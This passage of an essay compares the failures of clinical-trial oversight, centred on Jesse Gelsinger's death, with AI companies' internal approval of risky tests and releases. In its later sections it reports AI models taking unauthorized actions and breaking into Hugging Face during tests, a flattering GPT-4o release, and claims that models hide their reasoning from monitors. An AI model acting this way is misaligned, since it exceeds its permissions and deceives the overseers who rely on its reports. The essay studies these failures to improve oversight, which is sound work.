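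Her proposed trigger is also narrow. Without a financial conflict, as she notes, her rule would not have singled out the OTC trial for monitoring, although random checks might have reached it. The vector would have been just as dangerous if Wilson had owned no shares in Genovo. A rule that required monitoring for any trial of a new vector at rising doses would have covered this one either way.

Penn's monitors would also have worked for a university that held Genovo stock, much as an evaluator may depend on fees from the AI company whose model it tests. This could have made the monitors reluctant to report bad news. But staff with access to the laboratory records would have been better able to find the errors than an IRB reading Wilson's letters.

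### Later rules on investigators' shares

The outside panel, chaired by William Danforth, a former chancellor of Washington University in St. Louis, advised Penn in April 2000 to review its conflict-of-interest policies. It thought that owning shares "may be ill advised" for investigators and the university, even if this had no practical effect on a trial. The panel contrasted new therapies with investments in computer technology, which it said involved no responsibility for patients. That distinction is less reassuring now that AI companies have commercial interests in systems that could cause serious harm.

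The American Society of Gene Therapy barred investigators who held stock in a trial's sponsor from contact with the trial's patients, according to the summary of a *Conflict of Interest Workshop* held in September 2002. This rule would have changed little at Penn, since Wilson already had no contact with patients in the trial and Genovo was not its sponsor.

Penn went further in April 2003 with *Financial Disclosure and Presumptively Prohibited Conflicts for Faculty Participating in Clinical Trials*, which barred investigators with significant financial interests from a trial unless the university found "compelling circumstances" for an exception. Any share in a private company counted as significant if that company sponsored or supported the trial. For a public company, the threshold was $10,000 or 5% ownership. The ban covered the analysis of results as well as contact with patients. Neal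 Nathanson, who had chaired the committee that reviewed Wilson's case in 1995, was one of the two officials who announced the policy.

Wilson's shares would not automatically have brought him under the new rule, because he could have argued that Genovo did not support the OTC trial. His patents might have brought him under it, since the policy also covered ownership of a patent on the tested product. Penn could still have made an exception for him after considering the size of his interest, the risk to participants and whether the conflict was manageable. In 1995, it had decided that his conflict was manageable.

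The policy was also weaker on disclosure and monitoring than on ownership. An investigator who received an exception had to tell participants about the financial interest, but not its amount. The sentence in the OTC consent form might therefore have met this requirement. Penn would check that investigators were following the agreed restrictions by asking them for a written assurance at least once a year, and for more detailed reports in complex cases. Much of this check depended on the investigator's word. The policy did not restrict Penn's own shareholdings.

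A 2004 survey cited by Fretwell Wilson found that 81% of medical schools allowed researchers with significant financial interests, in compelling circumstances, to take part in research on people. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended a general ban on such participation, with exceptions. The ban would have covered anyone with substantial responsibility for designing, conducting or reporting a trial.

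In the same year, Wilson proposed letting people with financial conflicts help design a trial and interpret its data, but not conduct or audit it. Final authority would belong to people without such conflicts. He warned against extending the ban to every scientist whose university had licensed a patent on their work, because this would exclude many of the people who best understood a new treatment. Under his proposal, he could have contributed his knowledge of the vector to the OTC trial, but someone else would have sponsored it.

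Penn replaced its 2003 policy in 2012. Its more recent *Policy on Conflicts of Interest Related to Research* (2017) lets a university official decide in each case whether a researcher may keep a financial interest, usually after a committee review. The university must also monitor compliance with any restrictions until the project ends. This goes beyond an annual assurance, but it monitors the financial conflict, not whether researchers stop a trial when the protocol requires it.

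## Whether a different review would have prevented the death

The OTC trial had plenty of independent reviewers. Whether a different one would have saved Gelsinger depends on what that reviewer could see and do, not on the researchers' motives.

### Four powers a reviewer may have

In a *paper review*, the reviewer relies on what the reviewed party chooses to submit. *Data access* is the right to see the original records, such as laboratory results, instead of a summary. *Inspection* means visiting the site at a time the reviewer chooses to check whether practice matches the plan. *Stopping power* is the authority to halt the work, not just advise against it.

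A reviewer can have one of these powers without the others. By 1999 the RAC could do little more than review documents. Penn's IRB could stop the trial by suspending its approval, but it relied on Wilson's letters. The FDA could inspect the Institute and stop its trials, but until November 1999 its staff worked mainly from written reports. Outside evaluators of AI models can also have some of these powers and lack others.

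The table gives the least power that would have exposed each of seven failures.

| Failure | Power needed | Who already had it | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of participants | Paper review | RAC, FDA and IRBs | Certain that reviewers saw it, because they debated and approved it |
| Infusion route | Paper review, if someone reported the change | FDA, which approved it; nobody told the RAC | Nearly certain that the RAC would have noticed; Gelsinger would probably still have died |
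| Missed halt | Data access and stopping power | FDA, which had the cohort four results by January 1999 | Nearly certain to expose the breach; a halt still in force that September would have prevented the death |
| Ammonia level | Data access just before the infusion, and stopping power | No outside reviewer had the readings in time | Very likely to expose the breach; might only have delayed the infusion |
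| Misleading IRB reports | Data access | FDA had many of the results, but the IRB did not | Very likely to expose the errors; the IRB's response is uncertain |
| Monkey results | Data access | FDA, if it had known what to ask for | Likely to have changed the consent form; unlikely to have stopped the trial |
| Financial stake | Paper review | Penn's conflict-of-interest committee | Certain that Penn knew; unclear whether removing the stake would have changed any decision |

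Reviewers discussed the choice of participants and Wilson's shares at length and allowed both. A different committee might have refused. In *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, Fretwell Wilson notes that ethicists now question whether healthy people should ever face more than minimal risk in research. But a committee with that view would have applied a stricter standard to facts the RAC already had.

The errors in the IRB reports were harder to detect on paper, and Penn's boards had little time to look for them. The outside panel appointed by the University of Pennsylvania put their workload at three to four thousand protocols a year, with about 80 adverse events for every hundred protocols. That comes to 2,400 to 3,200 reports of harm a year, or roughly 12 to 15 a week for each of the four boards. More than 750 of Penn's active studies involved experimental drugs, according to Steinbrook. The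 panel advised Penn to cut the boards' workload, give them access to gene therapy expertise, and have them share reports of harm between trials that used the same vector.

Independence was a problem too. In *Eight Years after Jesse's Death, Are Human Research Subjects Any Safer?* (2008), Paul Gelsinger and Adil Shamoo point out that most members of Penn's IRB worked for Penn and may have favoured its research. Shamoo's organisation campaigned for the protection of people in research, and he and Gelsinger supported a bill that would have required a majority of every IRB's members to come from other institutions. That might have made the boards more willing to say no, but outsiders with the same workload would have read the same letters just as quickly. Federal rules already allowed an IRB to observe a study or send someone else to do so, but Penn's boards needed staff to do this.

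An FDA inspection in the spring of 1999 would very probably have uncovered the failures to halt the trial when required and the errors in the IRB reports, but not Gelsinger's ammonia level, which became a problem only in the last days before his infusion. Catching that would have required someone outside the team to check each participant's results just before treatment and have the power to withhold the vector.

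Another possibility was a data and safety monitoring board, an independent committee that examines a trial's results while the trial is still running. The NIH working group considered creating a national one for gene therapy. It noted that such boards usually oversaw single large late-stage trials, met only several times a year and did not review events as they happened. A board like that would have been too slow to catch the ammonia reading, but it could have reviewed the dose increases. The OTC team treated 18 people in 29 months, so a board could easily have met before each new cohort. It would have seen the full liver results from cohort four without depending on a cover letter.

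### Foreseeing the death and catching the breach

Steinbrook reports that in October 2003 Rebecca Harmon, chief public affairs officer of Penn's medical school, defended Penn by stating that the death was "simply not foreseeable" given the best scientific information of the time.

There is good evidence that the death was hard to foresee. None of the first 17 participants had a life-threatening reaction, including the woman who received the top dose before Gelsinger, and no RAC member had predicted one like his. Monkeys given the same dose per kilogram had only minor liver toxicity. In their own analysis, the researchers blamed the limits of animal studies, how steeply the vector's toxicity rises with dose, and large differences between people. Anyone who knows how the trial ended is also likely to overestimate how clear the warnings were beforehand.

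The defence is weaker on the protocol's stopping rule, as Wilson's choice of words shows. Before the *Washington Post* published its main investigation in November 1999, the reporter Deborah Nelson read parts of it back to him, including his earlier statement that no previous volunteer had suffered serious side effects. Wilson suggested that she had better write that there were no "life-threatening" ones, according to a passage quoted in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*. The new wording was accurate, but the protocol required a halt after one Grade III toxicity, even if it was not life-threatening and no one could predict what would happen next.

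A reviewer could therefore have prevented the death by seeing that a liver enzyme had reached 7.9 times the normal limit and keeping the trial on hold, without knowing anything about receptors or interleukin-6. Gelsinger would then not have received the vector on 13 September 1999.

It is much less certain that a hold would have lasted that long. The FDA had let the trial continue after the first Grade III cases, and it approved the final dose with the cohort four results on file.

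The IRBs, on the other hand, had never made this decision with accurate figures. With them, they might have asked for smaller steps between doses or refused to let the trial go any higher, and either could have saved Gelsinger. Still, the FDA's record suggests that a trial that properly observed every halt could well have reached the sixth dose, perhaps some months later and with a different volunteer.

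The panel appointed by Penn's president similarly warned that following every federal rule would not guarantee against another tragedy. That is true, and it limits what anyone can claim for better oversight, but it does not excuse the failures to halt the trial. Each halt would have given people outside the team a chance to reconsider the trial while the researchers had their own reasons to continue.

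### TGN1412, London, 2006

In a London trial seven years later, unlike in Gelsinger's, the researchers gave the drug as the approved plan required. The drug, TGN1412, was a monoclonal antibody, a laboratory-made protein designed to bind to one target, in this case on the immune system's T cells. The German company TeGenero developed it, and the contract research company Parexel ran the trial at Northwick Park Hospital. On 13 March 2006 six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. By midnight all six who received the drug were in intensive care with a violent release of cytokines, the class of signalling proteins that had also surged in Gelsinger's blood. They survived, though one lost fingers and toes, according to NIBSC, the British laboratory that tested the remaining drug. NIBSC found that nobody had tampered with the drug and that it was identical to the material used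 in the earlier safety tests.

According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man Studies* (2007), staff began a new infusion every ten minutes, giving the first man TGN1412 at 8:00 a.m. and the sixth at 9:00. Symptoms appeared one to two hours after dosing, so staff were already treating the last man by the time the first could have felt ill. Waiting a few hours after the first infusion would probably have spared the other five.

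Two independent bodies had reviewed the plan. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, approved it in January 2006. Its medical assessor did not question the use of healthy volunteers or the time between infusions, and described the balance of benefit and risk as favourable. The local ethics committee asked about payments to volunteers and screening for tuberculosis and HIV, but not why eight men would be dosed so close together. It also requested a report from a clinical immunologist. Only one of the three responses it received directly addressed the design of the trial. According to that response, which was on TeGenero's own notepaper, the drug might cause a cytokine release but the risk was low.

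In the TGN1412 trial, data access would have added little because the flaw was in the plan, where anyone could read it, and the regulator had the power to refuse. An inspection would not have found staff departing from the plan when they gave the drug. The MHRA concluded that errors in making or administering TGN1412 had not caused the reactions. The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reported that the agency found lapses at Parexel, such as having no formal arrangement for 24-hour medical cover.

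The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. Applied Clinical Trials' *Trial Catastrophe Lends Impetus to Reform* reported the group's finding that the laboratory and animal studies had met the regulatory requirements but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans". The regulator had checked that TeGenero did what the rules required, but the review had no one who would ask what might happen if the animal studies were wrong. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that every plan for a first trial in people justify the interval between participants and state how long safety results take to arrive.

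The OTC trial was better designed in this respect, because Wilson's team treated people one at a time, usually weeks apart. If they had treated all of cohort six in one morning, more people might have died.

The power to stop the trial did little good in London because the harm happened so quickly. All six men were already critically ill when the MHRA suspended the trial on 14 March. According to legal advice issued that month, only the MHRA could stop a drug trial, and an ethics committee with new concerns could only write to the agency. The MHRA's power was more useful for other trials. The agency identified six other first-in-human studies of higher-risk drugs that had not yet started, and their sponsors agreed to wait for expert advice.

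### BIA 10-2474, Rennes, 2016

In January 2016 one healthy volunteer died and four others developed serious neurological problems in a drug trial in Rennes, France. A French contractor, Biotrial, was testing BIA 10-2474, a pill developed by the Portuguese company Bial. The French government's social affairs inspectorate (IGAS) investigated. It could question any organisation within its remit, and those organisations had to cooperate (IGAS, 2016). No reviewer of the OTC trial had used such wide access before Gelsinger died.

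*Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), the inspectors' report, found no reason to fault the authorisation. The French medicines regulator had asked Bial for more information before approving the trial, and the ethics committee had made pertinent comments. Biotrial had passed two inspections in 2014. According to RAPS's *ANSM Committee Delves Into Nitty Gritty*, an expert committee set up by the regulator found that the animal studies met current standards and had shown no comparable neurological toxicity. Other companies had abandoned similar drugs because they did not work well enough, not because they were toxic. The injuries therefore seem to have been at least as hard to foresee as Gelsinger's.

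Even so, the inspectors thought the plan did not protect the volunteers enough. In the part of the trial that tested repeated doses, eight people started each new dose together, six on the drug and two on a placebo. Bial and Biotrial raised the dose from 20 to 50 milligrams without the previous group's results on how the body absorbed and cleared the drug. The protocol called for suspending dose increases if at least half of a group had severe side effects, but it did not specify what should happen if one person went to hospital. Neither the regulator nor the ethics committee had commented on how the dose would rise.

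On Sunday 10 January, the fifth day at 50 milligrams, a volunteer fell ill. A doctor saw him four times, and that evening he went to hospital. The next morning, at the usual hour, Biotrial gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose. By then he had been in hospital for more than ten hours. Biotrial's staff had recognised that the drug might be responsible but had not asked how he was. If they had phoned the hospital, they would have learned that his condition had worsened in the early morning. They did not tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask whether they wanted to continue. Bial and Biotrial suspended the trial that afternoon but did not inform the regulator until Thursday 14 January. The volunteer who fell ill on Sunday later died.

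d'Autume and Duhamel called the continued dosing, the failure to ask for renewed consent and the delay in telling the regulator three major failings. A monitor with data access and stopping power could have prevented the Monday dose. That would not have saved the man who died, and it might not have saved the others from injury, since they had already taken the drug for five days. In the OTC trial, the warnings had come well over a year before Gelsinger's infusion, so outside reviewers had much more time to act.

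Neither inspections nor a regulator's power to stop the trial would have helped on that Monday morning, because the regulator did not know anyone was ill. Someone at the site had to act within hours. A written rule suspending dosing after any hospital admission would have required only a phone call and no judgement about the drug. The Penn team had a rule of this kind but did not follow it, while Biotrial's protocol had no such rule for this situation and the reviewers had not asked for one.

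European regulators moved in this direction after each case. The Duff group made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). In 2007 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline on first trials in people, which it revised after Rennes. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* describes the advice on treating one person before the rest of the first group, and on leaving a set interval between participants in trials of repeated doses. The French health ministry announced that the minister had adopted all 19 of the IGAS recommendations.

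### Reforms in the United States

American reforms after Gelsinger's death focused on getting information to reviewers sooner. A new NIH rule barred researchers from enrolling anyone until the RAC had finished its review, and their institution's biosafety committee had to enforce it by withholding approval until then. NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2000) record that investigators could still reject the RAC's recommendations, but had to respond to them within 20 working days of enrolling the first participant. An institution that broke the rule could lose its NIH funding.

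According to the same minutes, the FDA wanted makers of retroviral vectors, another kind of disabled virus used in gene therapy, to test them for virus that could still multiply, and to keep testing patients after treatment. Noguchi, the FDA official, said that every sponsor complied with the product testing, because no trial could begin without it. A partial survey had found that few sponsors complied fully with the follow-up tests on patients. Investigators complained about the cost, and Noguchi said the FDA had few options, especially once a trial had stopped enrolling. The agency could reliably enforce a requirement that researchers had to meet before they could proceed, but it had much less influence over what they did afterwards, when most of the OTC trial's failures occurred.

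In March 2004 the NIH and the FDA launched a shared database of gene-therapy trials, the Genetic Modification Clinical Research Information System. It gave the public information about trials and let researchers report harm electronically. Such a system was clearly needed. Steinbrook reports that the NIH learned after Gelsinger's death that another centre had suspended a gene-therapy trial in June 1999 because three of its first six participants, all terminally ill with cancer, had died.

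An FDA representative told Paul Gelsinger that Jesse would still be alive if a system for reporting adverse reactions had existed before he joined the trial, according to Gelsinger and Shamoo. That seems too confident. A shared database would have given the RAC, other researchers and perhaps the Gelsingers much of what the FDA knew. But it would have saved Jesse only if someone had read the liver results differently from the FDA and then persuaded the agency, the IRBs or Jesse himself.

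The government also increased inspections of gene-therapy researchers and created two new offices to protect people in research. At Penn, the office that staffed the IRBs grew from 5 to 23 full-time employees between 1998 and 2005. But inspections remained rare in clinical research as a whole. Gelsinger and Shamoo cite a 2007 report by a federal inspector general, which found that the FDA inspected 1% of study sites. The agency had about 200 investigators for 350,000 sites. Gelsinger and Shamoo concluded that people in research were no safer than in 1999, though they acknowledged that the new reporting system was an improvement.

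Their verdict may be too harsh for gene therapy, which received much more attention than other research. But it is hard to tell whether the reforms prevented deaths. Gelsinger's death was the first directly attributed to gene therapy in about ten years of trials, so even a long period without another would prove little. Penn's boards could read more carefully after its staff grew, but the growth isn't evidence that they did so.

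### The end of RAC review and the Sarepta deaths

The NIH stopped reviewing individual gene-therapy trials in April 2019. Francis Collins and Scott Gottlieb, who led the NIH and the FDA at the time, had proposed removing the RAC from the process in August 2018. They argued that researchers now understood the field's risks much better, and that the RAC duplicated the work of the FDA and local committees. Harold Varmus had made much the same case in 1996. After the change, researchers no longer had to submit their protocols to the NIH or report harm to it, and the RAC, under a new name, began advising on emerging biotechnologies in general.

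The end of the RAC's veto was a modest loss if the aim was to stop dangerous trials, since the RAC had approved the OTC trial while it still had that power. The NIH's other function, publicly discussing the reports of harm that researchers sent it, was harder to replace because the FDA could not freely do the same.

The deaths in 2025 of three people who had received gene therapies made by the American company Sarepta show why this still matters. Sarepta sold Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. In March it disclosed that a teenager had died of acute liver failure after treatment, and in June a second such death. Neither boy could still walk, and Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could no longer walk. A third patient, a 51-year-old man, also died of liver failure that June after taking part in an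 early trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of viral shell.

Sarepta did not mention the man's death on 16 July, when it announced job cuts and a stronger safety warning for Elevidys. The public learned of it from news reports the next day. The company said it had reported the death to the FDA promptly. If so, the FDA knew about this third death from liver failure, but families considering Elevidys in early July did not. Under the rules in force before 2019, the trial's investigators would probably have had to report it to the NIH as well. Families already knew about the two boys' deaths, so news of a third might not have changed many decisions.

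The FDA halted Sarepta's trials in limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the disease the man had. Elevidys was already on the market, so the agency asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused to stop supplying patients who could still walk, but agreed three days later. The FDA let those shipments resume at the end of July. In November it restricted the treatment to patients who could walk and required the agency's most prominent type of warning about liver failure.

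## How AI companies approve their own risky tests and releases

Sarepta needed the FDA's permission to sell Elevidys, but AI companies mostly follow their own rules when deciding whether to run a hazardous test, use a new model inside the company or release it to the public. They publish these rules as safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

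### From test to decision

A company first has to find out what its model can do. Its staff might test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. They may switch off its safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be capable of it. This makes the test itself risky. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported incidents in tests where Anthropic's models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards. In one case, a configuration error in an outside party's test environment gave the model access to the internet.

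Staff then compare the results with a threshold, the level of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

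Next, the company writes down why it is safe to go ahead. Google DeepMind calls this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that can cover several models.

At OpenAI, both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders from different departments. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group judges the remaining risk and advises senior management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, and management then decides. A committee of the board can delay a major release until the company has resolved any safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025).

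Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, specialists draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can continue. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a role in the company's governance. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway.

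These internal reviewers have an advantage over Penn's IRB because they can get test results from colleagues instead of relying on a cover letter. The chief executive can also stop the work at once. But the people deciding belong to the organisation that wants to proceed, as Wilson's team did when it judged its own Grade III cases.

### Tests and internal use

Early safety frameworks mainly covered release, but a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The following month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had not monitored every run in which its models used tools. It had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous.

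OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

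This stopping rule is better than the OTC protocol's in one respect. If OpenAI's staff are unsure, the work should stop, whereas Penn's team treated participant 014 while the previous participant's liver injury was still unexplained. The rule also applies within minutes, which would have mattered in Rennes. But OpenAI's employees still decide what counts as a false alarm, and the company estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

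By late September, OpenAI wanted to go further, and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). The company called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

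Anthropic's policy covers internal models if they could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. It always covers models that do large-scale research without human direction. Anthropic has 30 days after recognising such a risk to publish an analysis, so employees may already be using the model when outsiders first read about it. The company also reviews models before deploying them internally, a process described in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. That report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, though Claude is one of the models assessed.

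Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large internal rollouts in September 2025, for models that reach certain thresholds, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

| Company | Hazardous tests and training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Isolation and monitoring, but no separate approval for each test in the policy | Review beforehand; published analysis if the risk is significantly greater | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
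| OpenAI | Safeguards during development at the Critical level; wider monitoring and isolation since August 2026 | Alignment tests and close monitoring | Advice from the Safety Advisory Group, then a decision by management |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety case review for large rollouts above certain thresholds | Safety case review above certain thresholds |

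AI companies still have their clearest approval procedures for releasing models. A researcher who wants to run another hazardous test may have to meet strict security requirements, but may not have to convince anyone that the test is worth its risk. Before anyone enrolled in the OTC trial, the RAC debated whether the trial was worth its risk.

### Who can change the rules

Each company can rewrite its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but management decides whether to adopt them.

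Google published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, most recently *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed several of the latest changes but criticised the new governance section as thin. It also objected that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

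Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them since February of that year. It posts new versions on its website with a log of the changes and, for most of them, a marked-up copy. This avoids the confusion at Penn, where the FDA and an IRB had different versions of the stopping rule. But Anthropic needs only its own board's approval to change its policy, whereas Wilson's team needed outside approval to change the stopping rule.

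The thresholds are more open to interpretation than a liver enzyme limit. One Anthropic threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research. The company would consider it crossed if, among other conditions, AI capabilities were improving at twice their earlier rate and automation was plausibly a major cause. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

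Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company said it had based the decision on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. The day before the filing, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but some of the policy's duties, including a minimum requirement for external review, apply only when a particular model crosses the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether the November decision triggered them.

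### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the stricter recommendations if its competitors don't.

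Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's current policy still contains two commitments to delay development and deployment if necessary. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. For as long as it believed it had a significant lead, Anthropic would then have to make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. The second applies if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.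 Neither commitment would require a delay in a close race against less careful companies. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Critics replied that Anthropic had gone back on its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In the comments on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people debated whether Anthropic had made such a promise. One participant said that his past writing on conditional commitments had aimed to influence government policy and had generally mentioned escape clauses. Someone replied by quoting a passage about delaying development "if needed" to put safeguards in place. This person conceded that the passage did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to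 read it as making an exception based on what other companies were doing.

GovAI's analysts judged that, on balance, it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. The OTC trial partly supports this view, since its strict written stopping rule reassured reviewers who did not know the team was ignoring it. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly. But the old commitment was most valuable when stopping would be costly and competitors would carry on, which is the situation Anthropic now treats as an exception.

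Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily delayed training of the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies had to slow down enough to manage the risks. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

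Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic would try 14 days. These steps show that a company can hold back without a binding rule, but they also leave Anthropic free to decide when it has waited long enough.

### Two earlier decisions

Two cases show how internal review can fail even when a company has a procedure for it. Both predate the monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced in August 2026.

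On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it excessively flattering and agreeable. According to an account OpenAI published the following week, the standard tests had looked good and people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because the other results were favourable. It began to withdraw the update three days later and called the release the wrong decision.

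The people in charge at Penn and OpenAI both relied on the evidence that allowed them to continue. Penn's clinicians trusted their own judgement over an ammonia reading that should have kept Gelsinger out of the trial, and OpenAI trusted its measurements over the experts' judgement. OpenAI promised afterwards to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even without a clear numerical result, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The monitoring introduced in 2026 addresses a different danger, models breaking out of a test.

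In the other case, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India in late 2022 without first asking its joint safety board with OpenAI, which was supposed to approve such tests. After Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that it had run a small test without the board's prior review, and said that the board had approved it later.

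The RAC was in much the same position when nobody told it that the OTC trial would use a different infusion route. A board can block a test only if someone asks its permission or if the technical system prevents the test from starting without its approval. OpenAI's board has since set up the committee that can delay major releases, and Microsoft published its own safety framework in 2025. Neither change would necessarily have revealed a small, unannounced test.

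### What the decision-makers stand to gain

Penn worried about Wilson's shares in Genovo because he could influence a trial that might make them more valuable. At an AI company, the chief executive who approves a model is also responsible for selling it. If the company holds back a model that customers would pay for, it loses revenue and competitors may catch up.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. They opened about 7% higher after Amodei announced a six-week training delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, but one morning's reaction is a poor guide to how they would treat a year's delay. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

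To avoid conflicts of interest, Anthropic's policy bars outside organisations that review its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. The same rule applies to the individual reviewers and their superiors. The policy sets no such condition for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. A rule like the one Penn adopted in 2003 for investigators with significant financial interests could prevent an AI company's chief executive from approving its models.

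As with Wilson, an AI company's financial interest does not prove that it bases its decisions on money. A catastrophe could ruin the company, and Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Still, the company gets most of the benefits of an early release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

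### Doubts among the staff

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

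Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were. The sources were anonymous, and the report does not show what share of the staff agreed with them. But some of their claims fit what the companies had already disclosed, including OpenAI's admission that its monitoring had been incomplete and its finding that Astra had reached the Critical level.

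The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or produced a misleading version of it that satisfied the people monitoring them. If so, the evidence in a safety case could be wrong even if everyone who wrote it was honest. Penn's IRB received misleading summaries of accurate laboratory results, so access to the data would have exposed the errors, but in an AI test the original records might themselves be misleading.

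An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might hold back even at a cost. This partly addressed a proposal, under discussion at both companies, to reserve the strongest models for internal use. That would keep the models away from malicious customers, but employees would still run them on the companies' own systems, with much less outside scrutiny.

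Employees are better placed than most outsiders to notice when a company departs from its rules. Anthropic gives the unredacted risk report to at least 200 of its employees, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The company must investigate each suspected breach reported and inform the board every quarter, or promptly if it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk. In the meantime, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the work continues.

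## The OpenAI evaluation of July 2026 and its investigation

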